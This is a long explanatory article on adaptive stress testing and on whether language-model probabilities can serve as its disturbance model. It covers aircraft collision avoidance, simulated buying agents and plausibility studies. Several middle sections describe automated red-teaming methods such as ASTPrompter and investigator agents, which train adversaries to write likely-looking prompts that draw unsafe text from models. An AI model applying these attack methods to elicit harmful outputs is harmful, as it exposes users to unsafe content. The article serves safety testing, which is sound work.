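# Language-model output likelihoods as a disturbance model for adaptive stress testing

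## What adaptive stress testing asks of a probability model

Adaptive stress testing (AST) tests a system in simulation by searching, usually with reinforcement learning, for the most likely sequence of outside events that makes the system fail. Researchers at NASA, Stanford University and several partner institutions developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software, and others have since applied it to self-driving cars, flight-planning software and ships. AST looks for the most likely failures because in many settings a tester can nearly always find some failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that nobody could avoid. A list of such crashes is of little use to an engineer, who wants to know about the most likely failures first.

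Every AST search therefore needs a probability model of the outside events, and its results can only be as good as that model. Engineers have statistical models of wind and pilots' commands. But a growing number of simulations run on language models, which generate text by predicting it a piece at a time. In these simulations, the outside events are pieces of text, such as a news item, a customer's message, or a persona (a written description of a simulated person that guides how a language model plays the part). The language model that wrote the text also assigns it a probability, and an obvious option is to use that probability directly in the search.

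Little published work examines whether a language model's probability can be used this way, but research on related problems suggests three answers. The first is that the probability can serve as the probability model without modification. The second, more cautious answer is that it can be used only to rank scenarios that closely resemble each other. The third and most sceptical is that a language model may propose scenarios, but their probabilities have to come from data. Hardly anyone has argued for these positions explicitly, so readers have to infer them from what researchers built and measured.

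### The objective and the reward

Lee and colleagues, whose article appeared in its journal version in 2020, start from a simulator with two parts. One is the system under test, the system whose failures the tester wants to find. The other is its environment. Time runs in steps. At each step *t* the simulator is in some state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and a disturbance *x<sub>t</sub>* arrives from the environment. A disturbance can be any random input: a gust of wind, or the behaviour of a pedestrian or another vehicle. The disturbance model, written *p(x | s)*, gives the probability (for continuous quantities, the probability density) of disturbance *x* in state *s*. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, so the likelihood of a whole path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. The goal is the path with the largest product among those that end in the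 set of failure states *E*:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, does the searching. Here the learner chooses the disturbances and so acts as the system's adversary. Its reward has three parts:

- an event reward *R<sub>E</sub>*, zero or positive, if the run ends in failure;
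- minus the miss distance *d*, if the run ends without a failure (for two aircraft, *d* is how close they came);
- log *p(x<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)* at every step before the end.

The miss distance helps the learner early on, when it has not yet caused a single failure and needs some way to tell a near miss from an uneventful run. The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning maximises a sum while the objective is a product. The log of a product equals the sum of the logs, and the logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the failing path with the largest sum of logs is also the one with the largest product. (Lee and colleagues credit this step to the convexity of the logarithm. That is a slip, since the logarithm is concave, and the property that matters is that it is increasing.)

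Suppose an aircraft flies for three steps and meets one gust at each. Gust strengths are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ("sigma") 1. The log-density of a gust of strength *x* is −*x*²/2 minus a constant of about 0.92, which cancels when comparing paths with the same number of steps. The aircraft can fail after one violent 3-sigma gust in otherwise still air, or after three moderate 1.5-sigma gusts that gradually push it off course.

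| Path | Gusts (sigma) | Sum of log-likelihoods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violent gust | 3, 0, 0 | −4.5 | failure |
| Three moderate gusts | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −3.375 | failure |
| Still air | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no failure, miss distance 2 |

The log-likelihoods of the two failures differ by 1.125, and *e* to the power 1.125 is about 3.1. The three moderate gusts are therefore about three times as likely as the single violent one, and AST should return them. Testing only against the hardest plausible gust would miss this more likely failure.

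The last row shows why the event reward has to be large. Still air loses no likelihood and loses 2 for the miss distance, for a total of −2. With an event reward of 0, the best failing path totals −3.375, so a learner that maximises reward will settle on calm weather and report no failure. In this example, any event reward above 1.375 fixes this. In general, the gap between the event reward and the no-failure penalty has to exceed the likelihood a failing path gives up. Nobody knows that amount beforehand, so testers make the gap very wide by increasing the reward or the penalty. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, note that the event reward is generally 0, in which case the gap has to come from the penalty. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, also give a failure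 0 and subtract a large constant from runs that end without one: 10,000 in a pole-balancing task and 100,000 for a car approaching a crosswalk.

If the gap is wide enough, the learner first finds a failure and then looks for a more likely one. From then on, *p* alone determines which failure the engineer sees.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested AST on prototypes of ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System that aviation standards bodies accepted in 2018 as the successor to TCAS. Both systems monitor nearby traffic and advise pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The researchers defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

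The disturbances were the pilots' commands for acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. When no advisory was active, all three were random. During an advisory, the simulated pilot obeyed it perfectly after a fixed delay of five seconds for the first advisory and three for later ones, and only the acceleration and turn-rate commands stayed random. The sensors had no noise. The probabilities came from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, a statistical model fitted to a large body of radar data from the entire U.S. airspace. The FAA had supplied ACAS X as compiled software that hid its internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of setting disturbances directly. The simulator then drew a command from the encounter model and returned its likelihood along with the outcome.

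In 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 search iterations each, the search found 18 near mid-air collisions. Random simulation from the same model, run on the same laptop for the same computing time, found none at any of the time budgets the team tried. In several of the 18 cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's response delay, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower of the two. In 100 searches of three-aircraft encounters, which started from an artificial arrangement on a circle, the search found 25 collisions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and none got out of the way. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

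The team also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions in each direction, the search found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a collision that TCAS avoided, and 39 paths for the reverse. The 28 came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, which agrees with separate studies that found ACAS X safer.

Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> for one altitude-crossing encounter and describe it as an unnormalized measure of likelihood. It is not the chance that the encounter will happen. Its value depends on the units of measurement and on the number of steps in the path, since each step multiplies in more factors. The densities of the encounters they describe range from 1.7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> to 2.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The highest is for an encounter in which an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet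 per second, a combination the team calls operationally very rare. In another kind of failure, a pilot suddenly accelerates towards a passing aircraft. The team writes that real cases are even rarer than the model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that make pilots cautious. Although this disturbance model was built from extensive radar records, it still needed correction by expert judgement for unusual encounters.

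### Three demands on the model

How good *p* must be depends on what the tester wants to learn. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance path that causes a failure, so it needs no probabilities. Most-likely failure analysis, which is what AST does, looks for the failing path with the highest likelihood. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system will fail when disturbances follow the model. The last two tasks need progressively more from *p*, and their needs can be stated as three increasingly strong requirements.

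**The model can be evaluated.** Given a state and a disturbance, it must return a likelihood. This requirement is easy to overlook because AST is known as a black-box method. Moss and colleagues point out that only the system under test can be treated as a black box. AST also needs the probability of each environment transition, and obtaining it may require access to the environment's workings.

**The model ranks failures correctly.** Of two failing paths, the more probable one must get the higher score. The size of the difference does not matter, so adding a constant to every path's total log-likelihood, or doubling all the totals, does not change which failing path scores highest.

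A score that ranks single disturbances perfectly can still rank whole paths in the wrong order. In a test of a car approaching a crosswalk, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) replaced the log-likelihood with the negative of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its average in standard deviations. For one gust, this distance is its size in sigmas, so the ranking agrees with the bell curve. For the three-step flight above, however, the unsquared distance gives the single violent gust −3 and the three moderate gusts −4.5, which reverses the order. Squaring and halving each distance restores it.

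**The model is calibrated well enough to give a failure rate.** A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. A failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing paths, so the absolute numbers now matter. Suppose real gusts have a standard deviation of 1.2, but the model uses 1. The two failures in the table keep their order, with true scores of −3.125 and about −2.34. But the chance that a gust exceeds a strength of 3 is 0.0062 in reality and 0.0013 in the model, so the model underestimates the probability of such gusts by a factor of 4.6.

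Finding the most likely failure requires a model to meet only the first two demands, but the result is correspondingly limited. Koren and colleagues observe that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. That bound applies to each failure individually, and a thousand distinct failures, each slightly less likely than the top one, can add up to a serious failure rate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that falsification methods, including AST, tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure rate directly, because estimating the whole distribution of failures also accomplishes the other two tasks. This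 is true, provided the model meets the third demand.

Aviation has enough data to attempt an estimate of the failure rate, but even there the estimate depends heavily on which encounters are simulated. Lee and colleagues reproduce official figures for ACAS X on several sets of simulated encounters. On nearly six million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup> with ACAS X and 2.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> with TCAS. On another set of 100,000 encounters, the probabilities were 1.9 × 10<sup>−2</sup> and 4.1 × 10<sup>−2</sup>. These are more than a hundred times higher, presumably because the sets contain different shares of dangerous encounters, but ACAS X was safer than TCAS on both.

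Other AST studies rely on much less than radar records. Moss and colleagues drew flight waypoints and winds from a multivariate Gaussian distribution. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a learner to steer two other ships into the path of a ship with collision-avoidance software. Their likelihood term is a bell curve over how sharply a ship changes its commanded angle from one waypoint to the next. They chose it to discourage abrupt turns and combined it with a second term that rewards interception courses. Their best learner caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases, which indicates how well the search works but can't be used to estimate a collision rate. A language model's probabilities could therefore be useful to AST while meeting a lower standard than the ACAS X work alone suggests.

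### Language-model probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Programs often sharpen or flatten the distribution before each draw, using a setting called the sampling temperature.

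By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The text's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of these token probabilities, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. This sum has the same form as an AST path score, which is much of its appeal. ASTPrompter, an AST system that looks for likely prompts that draw toxic text from a chat model, already takes its likelihood term from a language model.

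Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the model finds the text likely. If a model gives each token in a 20-token text a probability of 0.1, the text has a log-probability of about −46 nats and a perplexity of 10. A text of 40 such tokens also has a perplexity of 10, but its log-probability is about −92 nats. The AST objective is a product, so it corresponds to the total log-probability, and a tester who uses perplexity replaces that total with an average.

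A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, usually from a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Its probabilities are estimates of how text in that collection continues.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning (training on examples of requests with good answers), preference learning (training on people's choices between answers) and reinforcement learning. All three shift probability towards replies that the trainers want, so the model's probabilities are no longer estimates of how often people write something.

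### A market of buying agents

To apply the three demands to text, suppose eight buying agents in a simulated market order the same industrial component from a few suppliers every simulated day. Each agent is a language model with a budget and instructions. The system under test is the agents and the market's rules. It fails if the price doubles within ten days, because that would mean the agents had talked or scared each other into rushing to buy up the stock.

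On a given day the tester may inject a disturbance *x* as text. It can be an event, such as a notice that fire has destroyed the largest supplier's warehouse, or a persona for a new buyer, such as a purchasing manager who hoards stock at the first sign of shortage. On most days nothing arrives, and a full disturbance model must give that outcome a probability too. The state *s* is the market's history so far, including its prices, stocks and past notices, and *p(x | s)* is the probability that a market in that state would receive this event or buyer.

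Suppose a search finds two failures, much like the two in the flight example. In one, the fire notice alone sets off the run. In the other, three milder notices arrive on successive days: a port delay, a small price rise from one supplier, and word that a competitor is ordering early. A language model can score all four notices in a fraction of a second, which meets the first requirement. It is much less clear whether the scores would correctly show which failure is more likely, because they measure the likelihood of each notice's wording rather than of the event it reports. Estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how often such events happen, such as how many trading days in a thousand bring a warehouse fire. A model fitted to records of supply interruptions could provide that kind of figure.

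## The view that a language model's likelihood can be the disturbance model

The argument for using a language model's probabilities directly is that they cover disturbances other models cannot. The encounter model behind the ACAS X tests describes three pilot commands. Nobody has a comparable model for supplier notices, customer complaints or chat messages, because nobody can list everything such a text might contain. A language model doesn't require such a list. It gives every possible next token some probability, so any text that a search proposes gets a finite score, even a notice that no supplier has ever sent.

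A language model also fits AST's interface. Lee and colleagues accept any disturbance model written by experts or learned from data, so a language model could replace the encounter model in the ACAS X setup. The search would pick a random seed as before, the seed would determine the text the model samples, and the token probabilities would give the likelihood. The search could return to an earlier point in a conversation by replaying the seeds that led there, as long as the software produces the same text from the same seed.

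The largest gain is that a language model conditions each disturbance on what came before. AST assumes that disturbances are independent, which fits the market of buying agents badly because one agent's rush to buy gives the others a reason to rush. Suppose each agent replies with one word a day, "normal" or "double", and the model gives "double" a probability of 0.02 on a quiet day. The probability rises to 0.2 once another agent has doubled its order, and to 0.4 after two have doubled. The chance that three agents double in turn is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.0016. Three independent draws at 0.02 would give 0.000008, which is 200 times too low. A language model supplies the right conditional probability at each step because it computes every token's probability from all the preceding text.

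Hardly anyone has published this view as a general argument for AST. It follows from how language models work, and a few teams have built searches that depend on parts of it.

### When the language model is the simulator

In the one-word market, the program draws each agent's reply from the language model's distribution, so "double", with its probability of 0.02, comes up on 2% of quiet days over many runs. The likelihood is therefore the simulator's own transition probability rather than an estimate, and for statements about the simulator it meets all three of AST's requirements, including calibration. The tester must read the probabilities from the same distribution the program draws from, with the same instructions, history and sampling settings.

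This does not require the agents to resemble human buyers. If a company uses the same agents for its real purchasing, the simulated and deployed agents are the same program, so the likelihood of each reply to a given message is also its real probability. The likelihood does not measure how often each message arrives.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often AI agents that run code, manage files and use outside services fail because of the random draws in their own text generation. With a billion people running agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per run could produce many failures, yet a tester who ran the agent repeatedly would rarely see one. The paper therefore uses importance sampling. The tester draws runs from a proposal distribution in which failures are more common, and gives each run an importance weight, the ratio of its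 probability under the original model to its probability under the proposal.

Suppose a buying agent has a one-in-a-million chance of ordering a year's stock in a day, but does so in one run out of ten under the proposal. Each such run gets a weight of 0.00001. A thousand runs from the proposal contain about a hundred of them, so the estimated probability is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. A thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly contain none.

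The method can also go badly wrong through what the paper calls under-coverage. Suppose the agent has another way to fail, also with a one-in-a-million chance, and the proposal produces it only once in a billion runs. That failure has a weight of 1,000. Nearly every batch of a thousand runs will miss it and give an estimate of half the true failure rate. The rare batch that includes it will give an estimate of about 1.

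Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, treat automated red-teaming, the automated search for ways to make a model misbehave, as a sampling problem. They use a score over finished texts to define a target distribution, then sample from it. Their method estimates from a partial text how well the finished text is likely to score, and concentrates computation on the promising partial texts. They used it to sample undesirable outputs from a pretrained model. They also give bounds on the logarithm of the target distribution's normalising constant. If the target is the model's own distribution multiplied by a score of 1 for failing texts and 0 for all others, that constant is the model's total probability of failing. A tester could then get both a failure rate and a most likely failure from token probabilities alone.

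### ASTPrompter's reward

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP 2025) made the most direct use of a language model's likelihood in AST. Its co-authors include Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-developed the original AST method. The system under test is a language model without post-training. An adversary, also a language model, adds text to an ordinary conversation, and the tested model continues from there. The run counts as a failure if the continuation is unsafe.

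The disturbance is the adversary's text, and the tested model is also the disturbance model, so it both produces the failure and assigns a probability to the text that caused it. In the aircraft work, the probabilities came from radar records and did not depend on the collision-avoidance software.

The latest preprint, which has the same title and abstract as the published article, defines a reward that can be written as

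$$R = \alpha\, U(s') + \zeta\, U(a, s') - \gamma\, \log \text{PPL}(a \mid s)$$

where *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is the adversary's text, and *s'* is the tested model's reply. *U* is a score between 0 and 1 from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. The first term scores the reply alone. The second scores the adversary's text and the reply together, because two passages can each be harmless and become harmful in combination. PPL is the perplexity of the adversary's text under the tested model, so subtracting its logarithm rewards text that the tested model finds likely. The weights *α*, *ζ* and *γ* set how much each term counts.

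| Part of the reward | Original AST | ASTPrompter |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A constant at the end of a failing run | A score from 0 to 1 for every reply |
| Near misses | Minus the miss distance | No separate term; a middling score marks a near miss |
| Likelihood | Log-probability under a model of the environment, summed over the run | Log-probability under the tested model, divided by length and multiplied by *γ* |
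| Priority | Failure first, then likelihood | Failure and likelihood traded against each other |

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it does not penalize a text for being long. At each turn, ASTPrompter samples two candidate texts from the adversary, ranks them by the reward, and trains the adversary to prefer the higher-ranked one. It does not add up the likelihood of a path across turns.

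The priority matters most for what the search returns. Suppose *α* and *ζ* are both 0.5 and *γ* is 0.25. The first text has a log-perplexity of 2 and scores 0.4 on both safety measures, for a reward of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The second has a log-perplexity of 4.5 and scores 0.9 on both, for a reward of 0.9 − 1.125 = −0.225. The paper counts a reply as unsafe above 0.5, so only the second, less likely text caused a failure, but the first has the higher reward. The original AST reward would favor the second text because it puts a wide gap between failing and safe runs. ASTPrompter's reward would also favor the second text if *γ* were lowered to 0.1, with rewards of 0.2 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

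Hardy and colleagues expect the safety terms to dominate whenever a reply is highly unsafe. The likelihood term has no lower limit in theory, but they argue that a fluent adversary will not produce text of extreme perplexity. Their results make the dominance of the safety terms less certain. With *γ* at 0.25, the trained adversary's texts had log-perplexities from 0.841 to 7.551, which changes the reward by about 1.7, more than the tested model's unsafety score can contribute.

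### What the experiments found

The team started conversations from Reddit comments in the ConvoKit corpus. It had 3,103 samples, split into training, development and test sets, and kept only comments that Llama Guard rated as probably safe. The main experiment tested a trained copy of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, against an unmodified copy over three turns.

The team used four other sources of text for comparison. Two were copies of the same model, one untuned and one that the team fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. The other two were AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack method, and the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set (BAD), a collection of prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots.

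| Source of the prompts | Mean log-perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter (*γ* = 0.25) | 3.667 | 39.0% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 3.527 | 7.4% |
| Untuned copy | 3.067 | 2.6% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.415 | 5.7% |
| Human-written prompts (BAD) | 4.275 | 3.0% |

ASTPrompter drew unsafe replies about five times as often as the next best method and fifteen times as often as the untuned model. These figures come from one random seed, so their variation between runs is unknown. A separate transfer experiment gives a mean unsafety of 0.227 for Llama-3.1 8B against itself, compared with 0.425 in the main experiment.

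Hardy and colleagues understate their attack's effect when they conclude that it causes almost no change in perplexity compared with the model's normal text. Log-perplexity rose by 0.6, so perplexity went from about 21 to about 39. At those average rates, each token is about 1.8 times less likely, and a 20-token text is about 160,000 times less likely than a text of the same length from the untuned model.

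The same arithmetic applies to the abstract's claim that ASTPrompter's inputs are 2.1 times more likely to occur, which matches the per-token gap between ASTPrompter and AdvPrompter. For whole texts of 20 tokens, the ratio would be about three million. If whole-text likelihood is what matters, the paper therefore understates both how much more likely ASTPrompter's inputs are than AdvPrompter's and how much less likely they are than ordinary text.

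Likelihood trades off against success during training, even though the finished prompts with low perplexity drew unsafe replies most often across all the methods. When the team varied *γ* from 0 to 1, a smaller weight on likelihood gave more unsafe replies and higher perplexity.

The attack's strength also varied with the model trained as the adversary. In the transfer experiment, the team tested each adversary against Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen-7B and TinyLlama, which has about a billion parameters. The adversary built from Mistral reached a mean unsafety between 0.66 and 0.76 against all four, while the one built from TinyLlama stayed at 0.07 or below, even against TinyLlama itself. The team suspects that Mistral's pretraining lacked safety measures such as content filtering.

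### Likelihood under the model and probability in the world

ASTPrompter's likelihood term measures how likely the tested model would be to write the adversary's text itself if it continued the conversation. For some purposes, this is exactly what a tester wants to measure. Some defences reject high-perplexity prompts using nearly the same number, so they will let low-perplexity attacks through. The likelihood is also an exact probability when a model continues its own text, for instance in a long document or an agent's running notes.

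Hardy and colleagues also consider training, citing research suggesting that models learn more from low-perplexity text, which would make likely attacks better negative examples. In a preliminary test, they used conversations from their adversary to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to avoid unsafe continuations. The mean unsafety of its own replies fell from 0.160 to 0.076 in one test and from 0.082 to 0.046 in the other. When Llama Guard scored the adversary's text and the reply together, unsafety fell by only 12 to 15%. The experiment did not include a copy trained on high-perplexity attacks, so it cannot show whether the low perplexity helped.

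The abstract goes further and describes low-perplexity attacks as "more likely to arise during benign usage". But the team measured only the attacks' likelihood under the tested model, not how often people type them.

The experiments contain some evidence against using a language model's likelihood as the disturbance model. The tested model scored the human-written text in BAD as much less likely than its own text, 4.275 against 3.067, or about 3.3 times less likely per token. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that human-written prompts have higher perplexity than model-generated text. The comparison is not clean, because people wrote the BAD prompts to provoke a chatbot and not to continue Reddit threads, and the model's own text came from sampling settings that favour likely tokens. But if a model's likelihood were a good guide to what people type, it should not be so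 low for human text.

The transfer experiments also support this. Texts from the adversary trained on Llama had a mean log-perplexity of 2.07 when Qwen-7B was the tested model and 3.27 when TinyLlama was. The texts were not identical, since the later turns of each conversation include the tested model's replies. Even so, the per-token likelihood of one adversary's output differed by a factor of about 3.3 depending on which model scored it, whereas how often people write something does not depend on the model under test.

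So a tester has to decide what the likelihood is a probability of. If the language model produces the text in the simulation, its likelihood is the exact probability of that text in the simulator. If the model stands in for customers, suppliers or fires, the likelihood is only an estimate of a real-world probability, and it needs real-world evidence to support it.

### Likelihood as a realism term in scenario search

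Like ASTPrompter, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) adds a model's likelihood to a search. The paper trains language models to find prompts that make another model give a chosen response. The objective rewards prompts *x* that make the response *y* likely, with extra terms for diversity and fluency. The fluency term is the prompt's total log-probability under the tested model, not its log-probability per token. The paper includes this term because other automated attacks often find gibberish, which is easy to detect and block.

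With both extra terms at a weight of 1, the best possible investigator samples prompts from the posterior distribution

$$p_m(x \mid y) \propto p_m(x)\, p_m(y \mid x)$$

where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the tested model's distribution. In words, each prompt turns up in proportion to how often it would have come before that response if the model had written both. Suppose the model gives one prompt a probability of one in a million and a 20% chance of drawing out the response, and gives another prompt one in a billion and a 90% chance. The investigator would produce the first prompt about 220 times as often, although the second works better.

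This posterior is close to AST's objective, but AST looks for the single most likely failure, while the posterior covers all failures in proportion to their probability. It has the same limit as ASTPrompter, because the prior *p<sub>m</sub>(x)* describes prompts that the tested model would write. Li and colleagues do not claim that it describes users' prompts.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) handles the question more explicitly. Its method, RareTrap, starts from a stated reference distribution over prompts and estimates how often a model responds in some severe way to prompts from that distribution. The researchers tested ten models with openly available weights. Where they also ran direct random sampling, the two estimates agreed closely, but they make no accuracy claim for much rarer behaviour. A tester could choose a language model as the reference distribution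 and report, say, one severe response in 10,000 prompts from that model. That rate would be valid for a distribution that everyone can inspect, but it would apply to users only if they wrote prompts in similar proportions.

Other recent work assesses realism without computing a likelihood. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) penalises unrealistic driving with the function log(1 + exp(|*x*| − threshold)), which is about 0.05 three units below the threshold and about 3 three units above it, so everything comfortably inside the limit counts as about equally realistic. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (2025) asks three language models to judge whether a driving scenario is realistic, then asks again about slightly altered versions to check whether the answers stay the same. For conversations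 with AI systems, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) recruited 100 people to rate 100 scenarios on five qualities, including plausibility, defined as likelihood in real AI use. The average over all five was 4.10 out of 5. Penalties and ratings like these can filter out absurd scenarios, but they do not measure how many times more common one scenario is than another, so a search cannot multiply them along a path.

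The closest match to AST in this recent work is *SaFeR* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic situations. It represents the movement of vehicles as a sequence of discrete tokens, and a model predicts each token from the map and everything that has happened so far, much as a language model predicts words. To create a dangerous situation, SaFeR chooses the next token *w* for another vehicle near the self-driving car by maximising

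$$P(\text{collision} \mid w, \text{history}, \text{map}) \times P_\theta(w \mid \text{history}, \text{map})$$

The second factor is the token model's probability, which the paper calls the "Realism Prior". A separate constraint keeps the chosen movements physically feasible. The logarithm of the product is a collision term plus a log-likelihood term, each with a weight of 1. As in ASTPrompter, a safer, more common movement can therefore score higher than a risky one.

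The case for using likelihood as a disturbance model is stronger in SaFeR than in ASTPrompter, because SaFeR's model was trained on large collections of ordinary driving, with each token representing a vehicle movement. To the extent that the model has learned its data well, a high probability means that drivers often make that movement. A language model trained on web text has learned how often people write things, which is not a measure of how often drivers do them, even when the text is about driving.

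*TrafficAlign* (2026) tries to close that gap by aligning a language model with the real-world distribution of traffic before it generates scenarios. In an ablation, alignment produced more challenging scenarios for testing driving models. This is a good reason to use the method to find crashes, but it does not show that the aligned model's probabilities match how often the scenarios occur on the road.

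A counterpart to SaFeR's prior for the market of buying agents would need to be trained on a long run of trading days, with quiet days, port delays and warehouse fires in the proportions in which they happened. A general language model's training data contains many news stories about warehouse fires and very few about days without one.

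## The view that likelihood can only rank similar scenarios

A language model's probabilities could be badly wrong about how many trading days in a thousand have a warehouse fire and still be right that a fire is likelier than a meteorite strike. The middle view therefore uses log-probabilities only to compare nearly identical texts, where the one with the higher log-probability probably describes the more plausible event. It does not use them to estimate failure rates or to compare arbitrary scenarios.

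The evidence comes mostly from linguists and psychologists studying what language models have learned about grammar and the world, not from work on stress testing.

### Why the texts have to match

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one controlled respect. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal reason for comparing only such pairs. In their account, the probability of a sentence *s* depends on the message *m* that a writer wants to convey, and on whether the writer conveys it grammatically (*g* = 1) or not (*g* = 0):

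$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

A rare message can outweigh everything else in this sum. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" because people seldom write about several moons. The difference between two sentences' probabilities reflects grammar only when the sentences carry nearly the same message. The team tested its predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are unpaired.

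For a stress tester, by contrast, the event matters and the wording is a nuisance. The log-probability of a notice is roughly the log-probability of reporting that event plus the log-probability of choosing those words for it. (This split is not from Hu and colleagues, who treat the choice of words as part of the message.) If two notices differ in only one slot, most of the second term cancels when they are compared. If the wording differs throughout, that term does not cancel, and the tester cannot tell how much of the difference in log-probability comes from the event.

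*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses 70 sets of phrases that differ only in their ending, such as chilling a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). In five neural models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, the average log-probability per token fell in that order. A baseline that counts word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens could not separate the four categories, so the models were doing more than counting which words occur together. The study also controlled for how often each ending appears in text, since a rare word lowers the log-probability even when the event is common.

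The researchers first asked 50 people to rate how likely the events were, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable. The models' scores tracked these ratings overall, but varied widely among the events that people rated near zero. So for these events, a large gap between two model scores need not mean that people see any difference in likelihood.

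### Impossible and merely unlikely events

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether log-probabilities track how plausible an event is. It uses about 2,000 sentences in minimal pairs of three kinds. Some pairs turn a plausible event into an impossible one by swapping the nouns ("The teacher bought the laptop", "The laptop bought the teacher"). Others swap two people, which makes the event unlikely but possible ("The nanny tutored the boy", "The boy tutored the nanny"). The rest change the object ("The actor won the award", "The actor won the battle"). Volunteers had rated the plausibility of every sentence from 1 to 7.

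The team tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. A model got a pair right if it assigned the plausible sentence the higher total log-probability, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Implausible sentence | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (the laptop bought the teacher) | 0.93–0.97 | 0.93–0.94 | 1.00 |
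| Unlikely, people swapped (the boy tutored the nanny) | 0.71–0.82 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.95 |
| Unlikely, object changed (the actor won the battle) | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.99 |

Stress testing mostly uses events that are unlikely but possible, like those in the second and third rows, because impossible events are useless to a tester and everyday events rarely break anything. In the second row, the models misranked 18% to 29% of pairs, compared with 5% for people. The models did much better in the third row, probably because "actor" and "award" often occur together in text, while the nanny and the boy appear in both versions of their sentence and only the order shows who taught whom. In a shortage, "the supplier will ration the buyer" is plausible and "the buyer will ration the supplier" is not, but a likelihood score could easily rank them the wrong way round.

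Instruction tuning lowered the second-row scores for two of the three models. Mistral fell from 0.82 to 0.73 and Falcon from 0.79 to 0.74, while MPT stayed at 0.71. Only Mistral's drop was statistically significant. Much of the loss was in active-voice sentences. On the changed-object pairs, Mistral improved slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93. The effect is modest, but there is little reason to score scenarios with an instruction-tuned model when its base version is available.

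A pairwise accuracy of 0.73 is also less reliable when a search picks the best of many candidates. If a tester scores ten variants of a notice, the most plausible one ranks first only if it beats all nine others. At 73% per comparison, the chance of that is about 6% if the errors are independent and at most 73% if they all happen together. The real chance will be somewhere in between.

### One implausible turn in a longer text

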